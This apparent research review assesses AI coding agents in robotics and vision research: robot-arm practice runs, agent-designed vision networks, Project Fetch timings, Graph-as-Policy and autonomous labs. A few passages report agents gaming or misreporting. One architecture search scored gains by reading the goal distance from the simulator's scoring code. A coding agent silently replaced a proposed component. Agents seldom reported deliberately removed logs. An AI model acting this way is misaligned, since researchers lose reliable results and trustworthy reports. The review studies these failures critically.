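The physical tests used two robot arms and five tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, Push-T, turning a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling "SEAR" with lettered cubes. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each began with an empty library and had up to 12 hours per task. They also had to learn to reset the scene. Practice ended early if the agent succeeded ten times in a row, except in block stacking. A person then set up ten new scenes to test the finished program.

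Six practice runs reached ten in a row, but only one of the resulting programs passed every test.

| Agent and task | Practice time | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Push-T | 6 hours 34 minutes | 100% |
| Opus 5, banana | 2 hours 50 minutes | 80% |
| Fable 5.1, banana | 1 hour 46 minutes | 70% |
| Fable 5.1, cup | 4 hours 18 minutes | 70% |
| Fable 5.1, spelling | 4 hours 37 minutes | 40% |
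| Opus 5, cup | 9 hours 33 minutes | 40% |

The streak was still somewhat informative, since these runs averaged 67% in the tests, compared with 38% for runs that used up their time on the same four tasks. It overstated success mainly because the agents' own resets determined where each attempt started. Fable 5.1's reset never left a letter more than 48 cm from the nearer arm, but two of the test scenes did. Opus 5 never reached a streak on Push-T, but its practice was just as narrow. Only 10 of its 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

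Accidents also changed what the agents practised. Opus 5 knocked a cup off the table in its third hour, and its next 169 attempts, including the ten in a row, used the two remaining cups. In the spelling task, it knocked the S off the table. It noted in its description of the scene that the word could no longer be completed, but it kept practising for another seven and a half hours and then failed all ten tests.

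Wang and colleagues traced 116 failures and partial successes to find out what had stopped the robot. None of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 cases, the program stopped at a limit or rule that the agent itself had set, often after one bad attempt. For example, Fable 5.1 limited its reach to 49 cm with the gripper pointing straight down, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 56 cm. Like the faulty verifier, the limit stayed in place because the agent never tested it again.

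Overall, the finished programs scored 70.2% for Fable 5.1, 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 35.6% for Opus 5. Each score comes from one practice run per agent and task, so another run could easily change the order. GPT-6 Astra outscored Fable 5.1, 88.0% to 66.4%, when the models controlled the robot live and looked at new images as they went. Those live tests used only five scenes per task, and a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 for the finished programs.

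### General ability and success with robots

The simulation results are also relevant to cross-domain bootstrapping, because they include models of different general ability. Wang and colleagues compared each model's success without a library to its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from a range of general tests.

| Model | Coding agent software | Index, October 2026 | robosuite | RoboLab |
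|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 48 | 93.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 47 | 89.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 44 | 76.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | OpenCode | 34 | 70.5% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 34 | 70.0% | 23.1% |

Success rises steeply with the general-ability index, especially on the harder tasks. From Kimi K3 to Opus 5, the index rises by four points and success on RoboLab doubles. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are one index point apart, but their success rates on RoboLab differ by 15 percentage points, far more than the variation between repeated runs. On robosuite they differ by less than 5 percentage points, which is within run-to-run variation. If newer models follow the same pattern, a modest gain in general ability could greatly improve success on robot tasks that current models only sometimes solve.

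Five models are too few to determine the shape of that curve, and a one-point increase near the top of the index may represent a larger gain in ability than one lower down. Each model also worked through only one coding agent, so the table compares combinations of model and coding agent. The 15-point gap isn't fixed either, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 60.6% on RoboLab with Opus 5's library, almost as high as Opus 5 without a library.

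Being able to read images did not always lead to better results. DeepSeek V4 Flash handles only text, but it did better on RoboLab than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can read images and has the same index score. Nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Flash's RoboLab programs used the segmentation tool to find the object, then a depth image to work out its position. On LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO, it did worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the segmentation tool missed an object, DeepSeek V4 Flash had no other way to find it.

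## Experiments in which agents design vision models

The control programs in earlier experiments relied on vision tools that people had built, but research agents could also improve those tools. This should be easier to automate than manipulation, because once people have labelled the images, every trial runs in software and a script can score it. Researchers can also test two designs on exactly the same images, whereas identical conditions are nearly impossible to arrange with a real pin and a real hole. Training a large network can take days, but a laboratory can run more trials by adding chips, without building more robots.

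### From fixed menus to open-ended code

Neural architecture search belongs to AutoML, the older family of methods that critics compared with Karpathy's autoresearch. People first list the building blocks the search may use, the ways it may connect them and the range of each setting. DiNTS, a 2021 method for three-dimensional medical scans, searches first for a good pattern of connections and then for the operation at each point. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods can't propose a kind of component that isn't on the list.

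A coding agent can write a new component, change how the images are prepared, repair the training script or use ideas from published papers. But researchers often restrict what the agent may change, and some agent experiments end up close to the older kind of search.

### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

The largest experiment in this report by number of trials is in Li (2026), *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed networks that recognise collisions in dashcam video. They completed 10,469 trials over 27 days, using up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Li also makes Orze, the software that ran the search, so this is not an independent test.

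The dataset has 1,500 videos, half of which show a collision or near miss. In each design, a large pretrained network (the backbone) turns every frame into a list of numbers, and a smaller network (the encoder) reads those lists in order. The experiments trained only the encoder, so the system could compute the backbone's output once and store it, which kept each training run to about 3 to 10 minutes. The agents received a leaderboard and a log of recent failures, then proposed three to five designs at a time. An automatic routine added variations on the promising ones.

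The agents mostly chose from a menu:

6 backbones × 5 encoders × 4 ways of combining frames × 3 loss functions × 300 training set-ups = 108,000 combinations

There were also settings to choose, such as the learning rate. The agents went beyond the predefined options at least once, when they joined three backbones together, and the best network of that kind ranked tenth overall.

The winning design combined V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video instead of single images, with Zipformer, an encoder that other researchers had developed for speech recognition. Its average precision was 0.9245. This measure is 1 if the network ranks every collision clip above every clip without a collision, and about 0.5 on this dataset if the network guesses.

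### Why the 94% figure says little about skill

Li wanted to know whether the agents were designing networks or only adjusting settings, and answered with an analysis of variance:

share explained by architecture = variation between architectures / total variation

Across 838 experiments, the choice of architecture, meaning the pairing of one backbone with one encoder, explained 94% of the variation in scores. Li takes this as evidence of genuine architecture search.

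But the figure mainly reflects how much the options differ, regardless of who chooses between them. If networks with a good backbone scored about 0.90 and networks with a bad one about 0.56, each give or take 0.03, architecture would explain about 97% of the variation even if the backbone were chosen by coin toss. In Li's data on a second set of collision videos, a random procedure chose all 31 designs, and architecture still explained 75% of the variation.

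The share also depends on how often each architecture appears, and it fell from 94% to 50% when Li took ten experiments from each architecture. Among networks that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. The agents' main discovery was therefore one good backbone, V-JEPA 2, which they first tried after about ten days of working with image-only alternatives.

A comparison with random search is more informative. Li trained 172 randomly chosen designs and tracked the best score so far.

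| Experiments completed | Agents | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.975 |

The agents were ahead, but random search had closed half the gap by the hundredth experiment. The agents also had a head start, because their count begins after the last bug fix, when they had already completed 7,466 experiments and had known for about a week that V-JEPA 2 worked well. Random search began with no results and spent most of its trials on other backbones. A random search that used only V-JEPA 2 would have better tested what the agents added after that discovery.

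### Silent bugs and unexplained scores

Much of the improvement in the dashcam project came from repairs to the software. Between 25 and 27 February, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 in jumps that coincided with fixes to four faults:

- the system used the wrong data split, so it tested 8,730 experiments on contaminated data
- it ignored the loss function that the agents had chosen
- it ignored their choice of how to combine frames
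- it ran networks differently in testing than in training

For thousands of experiments, the agents drew conclusions about designs that the software had never built. Four faults had let the code keep running, and Li credits people with finding the ones that silently changed the agents' designs. A language model handled crashes well, repairing 52 of 64 on the first attempt. The agents kept working while the faults were being fixed, so the fixes may not account for the whole rise in that period, but Li concludes that they drove most of the improvement over the full project.

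Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments have complete records of their settings, and 78% lack a reliable record of which agent proposed them, so the data can't show whether Claude or Gemini was the better researcher.

The reported scores are inconsistent. Li gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole project, but in the comparison with random search, the agents reached 0.985 after 50 experiments and 0.990 after 500. Even random search scored higher than 0.9245, at 0.965. Li describes both sets of numbers as average precision on validation data and doesn't explain the difference. The comparison may still be fair if the agents and random search were scored on the same test, but 0.985 shouldn't be quoted as the winning network's accuracy. The validation set also had only 177 videos, so choosing the best of thousands of networks on it would favour those that scored well by chance.

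### Medical imaging, from near zero

Medical imaging offers better comparisons because researchers have run public competitions on it for years. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) turned ten of these competitions into 20 tasks for agents, such as outlining a stroke on a brain scan. An agent had 24 hours and an H100 chip to prepare the data, train a network and submit predictions.

Three research agents running GPT-5 did very badly. Their average percentile against leading human competitors was between 5 and 12, and most submissions ranked below every human entry. The usual score for outlining is the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the predicted region overlaps the correct one:

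Dice = 2 × area of overlap / (predicted area + correct area)

On the stroke task, the best agent scored 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the best human entry. In a separate test on older competitions, agents given the winners' reports still mostly couldn't reproduce the results. Giving agents three days instead of one made little difference on most of the tasks the researchers retried.

Kenia and colleagues attribute the agents' weak results to a lack of engineering skill. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a widely used program that applies fixed rules to configure a suitable network for a given set of medical images. They also left most of the chip's memory unused. The researchers consider the choice of language model less important, but on the stroke task one agent scored 0.00 with GPT-5 and 0.65 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. That is a large change from swapping one component, though 0.65 was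 still well below the top human scores.

In *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AMID on the same 20 tasks. AMID first examines the data and lists several methods it can run, including nnU-Net and pretrained medical networks. Worker agents try these methods in parallel, then concentrate on the most promising. A separate reviewer checks each submission's code and outputs to confirm that the worker used the right data split, calculated the score correctly and produced a complete set of predictions. A result that fails these checks can't influence which method the system picks.

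AMID beat the best earlier agent on 19 of 20 tasks and tied it on the other. But AMID used GPT-5.5, and the earlier agents had used GPT-5. Liu and colleagues also ran the earlier agents with GPT-5.5 on three tasks, which helps separate the effect of AMID's design from the effect of the language model.

| Task | Best earlier agent, GPT-5 | Best earlier agent, GPT-5.5 | AMID, GPT-5.5 | Human reference |
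|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find, number and diagnose abnormal teeth (average precision) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Outline tissue types in pathology images (Dice) | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Classify connections between brain arteries (accuracy) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

On the tissue task, nearly all the improvement came with the newer language model, as cross-domain bootstrapping predicts. On the dental task, the newer model didn't help the earlier agents at all, and the improvement came from AMID's way of working. AMID's solution combined a standard object detector with rules about the order of teeth in the jaw, so that a tooth's position helped determine its number.

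AMID reached or passed the human reference score on four of the 20 tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the competitions' test images are private and AMID was tested on images taken from the public training data. This also left AMID with less data to train on. A pretrained network that an agent downloads may already have been trained on some of those public images.

The failures had different causes. In a task to improve poor ultrasound images, AMID scored 0.19, compared with a human score of 0.91. The more promising methods trained slowly and looked unstable at first, so the system dropped them in favor of one with better early results. Any agent that ranks ideas by short trials risks this mistake. In one of the artery tasks, AMID fell back on a fixed pattern of connections instead of reading each scan.

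### Camyla and the strength of ordinary baselines

Camyla, a system built by Gao and colleagues, uses agents to design segmentation networks. It reads recent papers, proposes new network components and writes the code. Two coding agents attempt each change, and Camyla keeps the better version. Data preparation, the loss function and scoring all come from nnU-Net, and the agents replace only the network inside it.

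This arrangement seems to make the work much more reliable. Camyla finished all 26 datasets that the researchers had kept out of its development. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, running Karpathy's autoresearch loop with the same documentation, finished 18, and Codex with GPT-5.4 finished 12.

The full test used 31 datasets, and the researchers chose only ones published in 2025 to reduce the chance that the language models had seen them. For each dataset, they trained up to 14 existing networks, including nnU-Net's own, and took the best as the baseline. They ran Camyla once with each of two language models proposing the ideas. It beat the baseline on 18 datasets with DeepSeek V3.2 and on 22 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

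Some of those wins were very small. Camyla won if its Dice score was more than half a percentage point higher than the baseline's, or if the two scores were within half a point and Camyla drew more accurate boundaries. Half of the Sonnet run's 22 wins came from the boundary rule, and in four of those Camyla's Dice score was slightly below the baseline's. The scores that decided the wins also guided the search, which favours a system that tries 17 to 28 changes per dataset and reports the best.

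The average gain in Dice was 1.9 points with DeepSeek and 1.2 with Sonnet. In each run, the gain was about 18 points on one dataset of lung tumours, which the researchers had used while developing Camyla. Without that dataset, the averages fall to about 1.3 and 0.6. Some baselines are also uncertain. For ultrasound images of mouse brain tumours, Gao and colleagues list the baseline as 50.1% in one table and 42.7% in another. The Sonnet run scored 47.8%, so it beat the baseline only if the lower figure is right.

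Auto-nnU-Net, an older kind of search that only adjusts nnU-Net's settings within fixed limits, did nearly as well. It scored 0% on one dataset, which lowers its average a lot.

| Method | Average Dice, all 31 datasets | Average without the dataset on which Auto-nnU-Net failed |
|---|---|---|
| Camyla with DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Camyla with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Auto-nnU-Net | 64.3% | 66.4% |

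A complete failure is a real disadvantage, but an engineer would notice it at once. On the lung tumours, where Camyla made its largest gain, Auto-nnU-Net scored 47% to Camyla's 42%. DiNTS was much weaker, averaging 58%.

Camyla's freedom helped most on tasks such as outlining the optic disc in photographs of the eye. One proposal included a component that processes complicated parts of an image in more detail. The coding agent's first version replaced this component with a fixed grid, without flagging the change, and scored 61%. Camyla checks its code against the original proposal after a poor result, and this check revealed the substitution. The full version scored 82%, compared with 71% for the baseline. But the Sonnet run reached only 70% on the same dataset, so the result depended heavily on which ideas a run produced.

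On seven datasets, neither run beat the baseline. Some of these, such as dental X-rays with a baseline of 96%, left little room for improvement. On scans of the intestine, none of the 60 attempts across the two runs beat the baseline.

### Changing what a navigating robot notices

An agent can also improve perception without training a network, by changing how a robot uses its camera images. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to four published robot systems that use a language model to make decisions. They used three search methods, all built on coding agents, that changed how the systems' components were connected and tested the results in simulation.

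The clearest success was with MapGPT, which follows written directions through a building. Two of the search methods independently found that it was reacting to meaningless differences in elevation, and each made it less sensitive to them. One added a deadband, which treats small differences as zero. On routes not used in the search, these changes alone raised the success rate from 39.4% to about 45%. The other changes selected alongside them had little effect or worsened performance.

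The researchers then tried one version on two real robots, one with four legs and one with wheels and an arm. Successes rose from 18 of 48 attempts to 24 of 48, an encouraging result that could easily be chance. Two changes to a different system, which explores a room to answer questions about it, made no difference on the robots.

Other results show how a search can go wrong. One redesigned navigation system gained 4 points during the search but lost 9 on new routes, mostly because of a voting step the agent had added. Another appeared to gain 9 points by reading the true distance to the goal from the simulator's scoring code. The researchers also deliberately removed some logs to test whether the agents would notice. Only one of the three search methods reported the missing logs, and it did so late. The dashcam agents also tended to miss faults that don't stop the program.

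The search methods stayed the same, so this was not recursive self-improvement in the stricter sense. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limitation in several visual-agent systems that their developers call recursive self-improvement.

### Thin evidence on the vision that robots need

Robots mostly need to detect everyday objects and judge how far away they are, and there is little evidence on whether agents can improve those abilities. The detection results above come mainly from images of teeth, cell nuclei and blood vessels. Li's networks classify driving clips by whether they contain a collision, but don't locate other cars or estimate distances. None of these studies had an agent design a network for depth estimation.

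The medical results may not carry over directly to robotics. A robot's camera moves, its surroundings change and it needs an answer within a fraction of a second. The medical tasks scored only accuracy, so an agent could combine several large networks without a penalty for being slow. Still, the work of preparing data, choosing a pretrained network and adapting it is much the same, and the jump from near zero in December 2025 to AMID's results in 2026 suggests that agents are quickly getting better at this work.

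### How well the models themselves see

An agent can design a vision network without being good at interpreting images, because a script scores the network against labels. On the RoboLab tasks in SEAR, a text-only model outscored one that could read images. Image understanding matters more when an agent looks at images to diagnose a failure, label data or decide whether a trial succeeded.

Models still make simple mistakes in that kind of work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. On that measure, the top five averaged 86%, and most models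 did worse on vision than on text.

| Model | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped far less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its reliability rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

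These figures exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary images. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and individual people answered about 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly. The best models are therefore at least as accurate as a typical person on a single try. But two other benchmarks also suggest that perception is a weakness. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), for 62% of the counting questions, all eight models tested failed on all three tries, though GPT-6 Astra was not yet among them.

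A model can program robots even if its own vision is weak. Opus 5.5 scored only 51.5% on the vision questions, but its ASPIRE programs reliably solved the CaP-X tasks with the help of separate vision tools. The greater risk is using a model's own judgement as the verifier. About half of the reliability shortfall that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and asking the same model again would not catch those errors.

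## Timed comparisons with human teams and results from working robots

Testing whether agents are faster than people requires timing people on the same job. Anthropic did this in August 2025 with a robot dog and a beach ball. It randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots, into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without.

### Two teams and a beach ball

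Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gave the teams one day to work on eight tasks. They began by driving the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that maps the surroundings), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to get the robot to track its position, detect the ball and bring it back without human control.

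The team with Claude finished seven tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find it, walk up to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude followed some of that advice, ruled out the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, without which the gap between the teams would probably have been larger.

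After that, the team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing the steering program and tracking the robot's position. Its steering program was harder to use, because it showed the operator occasional still images instead of live video. The Claude team worked in parallel on several ways to track the robot. One was nearly right but had its coordinates flipped, and the team switched to a different approach before coming back to fix it.

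With only one team in each condition, luck could explain much of the difference between them. If Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would still have had an even chance of finishing first. That team also finished the opening task faster without using Claude, because it happened to get the only standalone controller while the other team had to use a phone app. All eight participants used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would have shown a smaller difference.

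### Claude without a team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In a second phase of *Project Fetch*, published in June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave Opus 4.7 five of the tasks and ran three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task.

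| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team that used Claude and 38 times as fast as the team that didn't. Its times varied little between trials, but one attempt to detect the ball took much longer, probably because the model had chosen an outdated detection algorithm.

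These ratios compare an agent with beginners on their first day with the robot, and the company that made the model also chose the tasks and did the timing. The second phase left out driving the robot with the hand controller, and Ilie and colleagues didn't time a person using Claude's steering program to retrieve the ball. The gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to reverse the result, but an experienced engineer could have been much faster than either team.

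The comparison between the two models doesn't depend on how good the human teams were. In less than a year, Claude went from failing to connect to the robot to finishing five tasks in about 12 minutes. Ilie and colleagues credit more general scaling of the models rather than a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. If so, progress in language models clearly carried over into robotics work, at least for tasks like these.

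Opus 4.7 still couldn't complete the hardest task, getting the robot to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it toward the starting point, but didn't control the ball well enough to get it there. The volunteers could do this by hand after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers also wrote a program that fetched the ball, but Ilie and colleagues don't report how long that took.

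### Setting up a robot and doing research with it

Other people have already worked out how to connect to a robot's camera, and the solution is in the documentation or in public code. The agent can also check almost at once whether it has succeeded, because the video either appears or doesn't. It can try again in seconds without moving the robot, and it needs to succeed only once.

Research on a skill such as inserting a pin has none of these advantages, since nobody knows in advance which change will work and each one needs repeated physical trials. The robot dog also came with software that handled walking, so the agent could tell it to move forward at a certain speed without working out how to control its legs. Ilie and colleagues note that none of their tasks involved this kind of low-level control.

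The time saved can therefore be a small share of a longer project. On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 took just under three hours less than the team that had Claude. In PyRUA-REAL, the agents practised for 45 hours before their first success at Push-T. If that project had also needed three hours of set-up, removing all of it would have cut the total time by only about 6%.

Three hours matters much more to someone who wants an off-the-shelf robot to do a simple job that afternoon. Faster set-up could also let more people without robotics training start experimenting. But Project Fetch measured only one of the four meanings of "speed up", elapsed time, and only on short tasks.

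Other timed comparisons don't include engineers. For example, ENPIRE's agents reached 100% success on pin insertion sooner than a comparable human-in-the-loop method, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*. However, people in such methods guide the robot's practice and don't do the research.

### Graph-as-Policy and an expert's program

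In *GaP*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) included an expert in one of their tests. Their method, Graph-as-Policy, is a form of code-as-policy for jobs that a robot repeats all day with some variation, such as packing groceries of different shapes. It assumes that people already know the workspace, the shapes of the objects and the range of places where they might be.

The robot's program takes the form of a graph. Each node does one job, such as taking a picture, finding an object or planning a grasp, and the links between nodes carry data or determine what runs next. Agents build and improve the graph like this:

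1. One agent divides the task into parts, such as turning on a stove and picking up a pan.
2. Other agents build a small graph for each part from a library of 51 ready-made skills, and software checks that the pieces fit together.
3. The system runs the whole graph in simulation with the objects in many different positions, and agents revise it based on the failures.
4. The system rejects any revision that lowers the success rate or slows the robot down on 100 new simulated arrangements.

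The finished graph runs without the coding agents, though it may still call a vision-language model to interpret images. On a popcorn-making task, ten rounds of revision took at most two and a half hours and raised success in simulation from 33% to 94%. One revision changed the vision tool's target from the whole pan to its handle. The final graph succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot arm.

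The comparison with the expert used a simulated task in which two arms lift a crate off a stack, flip it and put it on a washing machine table.

| | Agents' graph | Expert's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 150 trials | 143 | 148 |
| Average time per crate | 179 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Crates moved in a three-hour run | 55 | 58 |

The results are close. The agents' graph failed seven times and the expert's twice, a difference that could be chance, but it could matter in a factory if a worker has to clear up after each failure. The test compares the finished programs, but not how long they took to develop. Timing an experienced engineer on the same job, with and without agents, would test more directly whether agents speed up the work.

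Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system isn't yet reliable or fast enough for industry. On a real arm, it took an average of 67 seconds to move one grocery item, while they put the industry standard at about 7 seconds. In a test with USB-C cables, 121 of 130 insertions succeeded. But when the robot had to fill seven sockets in ascending order, it completed the sequence in only two of five attempts.

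The method did much worse when another group, Jia and colleagues, compared it with their own live-control system. It completed none of the physical tasks they tried it on. Unlike their ASPIRE programs, the graphs went from simulation to the robot with no refinement on the real arm. The tasks were also different, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success at packing groceries is weak evidence of success at assembling parts.

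The graph structure may also matter less with stronger models. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. When one copy of it wrote an ordinary Python script instead of a graph, success fell to zero because it called the supplied functions incorrectly. In RHO and ASPIRE, larger models wrote working programs without a graph.

In later work, the Berkeley researchers also used an agent to build the simulator. A Chinese newspaper report on the university's 9 November announcement, *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), describes a test in which a robot wiped ink off a metal bar with a sponge. OpenAI's Astra model received a video of a real robot doing this and access to simulation software. In less than an hour, it built and tuned a simulation that included the sponge changing shape under pressure. Agents used the simulation to develop a program that then worked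 on the real robot.

In one trial, the robot knocked the bar over because the model had misjudged the bar's weight, which is hard to estimate from a video. The researchers gave the model a video of the failure so that it could correct the simulation and the program. SimEX learns from real trials in a similar way. Building a simulator in under an hour is impressive, but the newspaper report gives neither a success rate nor the time an engineer would have needed.

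### Four more parcels an hour

According to the same announcement, the approach is already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots for warehouses, used it to analyse sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. Each updated robot reportedly sorts more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, and about 30% of the company's US fleet has the updates. Ambi Robotics says it has deployed hundreds of robots, so dozens or more probably have the updates.

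*I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Ambi's own account of how it got this result. Agents analysed 500 events from working robots and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi then tested all three for ten days on robots in customers' warehouses. Two slowed sorting. The third sped it up by 4.2 parcels an hour, and Ambi deployed it more widely.

The hourly figure helps explain the yearly one:

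15,000 parcels a year ÷ 4.2 parcels an hour ≈ 3,600 hours a year

That is about ten hours of operation a day. The yearly figure looks like a projection from the ten-day test, since an actual count would require running a robot for a year.

Ambi Robotics' *AmbiOS* reports that the company's robots have handled more than 150 million items in 250,000 hours, or about 600 an hour. An extra 4.2 an hour would be an improvement of about 0.7%. This estimate is rough because the totals cover more than five years and include robots that stack parcels as well as ones that sort them. Still, the gain for each robot is modest, even if it's worth having across a large fleet.

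A change that small is also hard to measure. The mix of parcels differs between warehouses and from day to day, and neither Lorica nor 张 gives a margin of error or the number of robots in the test. If none of the three fixes had any effect and each measurement was equally likely to come out slightly high or slightly low, exactly one fix would appear to help 37.5% of the time. Ambi may have more data that rules out chance, but the published totals don't.

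The researchers also have a stake in the company. Ken Goldberg, the last-named author of the Graph-as-Policy paper, founded Ambi in 2019 with members of his Berkeley laboratory, according to an article on the Ambi Robotics website. The university was therefore publicising commercial results from its own professor's company. The figures may be correct, but they are not an independent evaluation.

The agents' job at Ambi was also narrower than the one in the laboratory tests. They proposed changes to robots that already worked well. People didn't need to build a new verifier or reset routine because, unlike most research laboratories, Ambi had a constant stream of parcels from the warehouses and could count how many each robot sorted.

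Even there, testing took far longer than development. The agents produced the fixes in about ten hours, and the trials took ten days, or 240 hours. Producing the same fixes instantly would have shortened the whole process by only 4%. Ambi couldn't safely skip the trials, because two of the three fixes made the robots slower.

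## Evidence from autonomous laboratories

Chemists and biologists were automating physical experiments long before research agents existed. In an autonomous (or self-driving) laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) describes such a laboratory as a set of digital tools and automated machines that work together towards a goal, such as improving a material. An ordinary automated laboratory may have the same machines, but people decide what to run next.

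Autonomous laboratories provide the longest record of automated research that depends on physical trials. They also use robots and create demand for more. According to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, investors have put $235 million into Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories that it calls "AI Science Factories", and $52 million into a company called Medra. Medra's chief executive says its robots can operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists already use.

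### From the Robot Scientist to Coscientist

Ross King and colleagues introduced the Robot Scientist in 2004. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with demonstrating automated cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. King later built a robot scientist called Eve for drug discovery. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that King's group has since added language models to Eve and used it to study brewer's yeast. The system proposes questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. King says people remain essential for setting priorities, judging the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight.

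In 2020, another group's mobile robotic chemist searched for better mixtures of photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive chemical reactions.

Coscientist, a 2023 system, used a language model to direct experiments. The model could look up information, write code and operate laboratory equipment. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it also used feedback from experiments to interpret measurements and repair its own code. The reactions it ran were well established, and most used palladium to join two molecules. Coscientist showed that a language model could plan experiments and run them on laboratory machines, but not that it chose experiments better than older software.

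### A-Lab and the 41 compounds

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, set out to make solid materials that computers had predicted but that were not in a standard database of known crystals. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. An algorithm used this measurement to decide whether the synthesis had worked and, if not, changed the conditions for the next attempt. In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The laboratory ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

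Robert Palgrave of University College London soon questioned the analysis, and he and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reviewed the products with several colleagues. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the materials was new. A-Lab had misidentified most of them, and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

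The most common problem was that the prediction software gave each element its own fixed positions in a crystal, even when different elements can share the same positions at random. Sodium and potassium atoms do this in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example. As a result, an ordered version of a known mixture could look like a new compound. Ordering often adds peaks to the X-ray pattern, but if two elements scatter X-rays almost equally, the pattern may not show which version the laboratory has made. Leeman and colleagues think two thirds of A-Lab's reported successes were probably known, disordered materials.

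They also argue that a good match to the target isn't enough, because a researcher must rule out known materials that would explain the same pattern. The faulty verifier in SEAR had a similar weakness, since its calibration examples never included an object in the wrong place.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab group, first replied that the aim was to "demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. The group later published a formal correction in *Nature*. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive,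 which lowers the success rate from 71% to a little over 60%.

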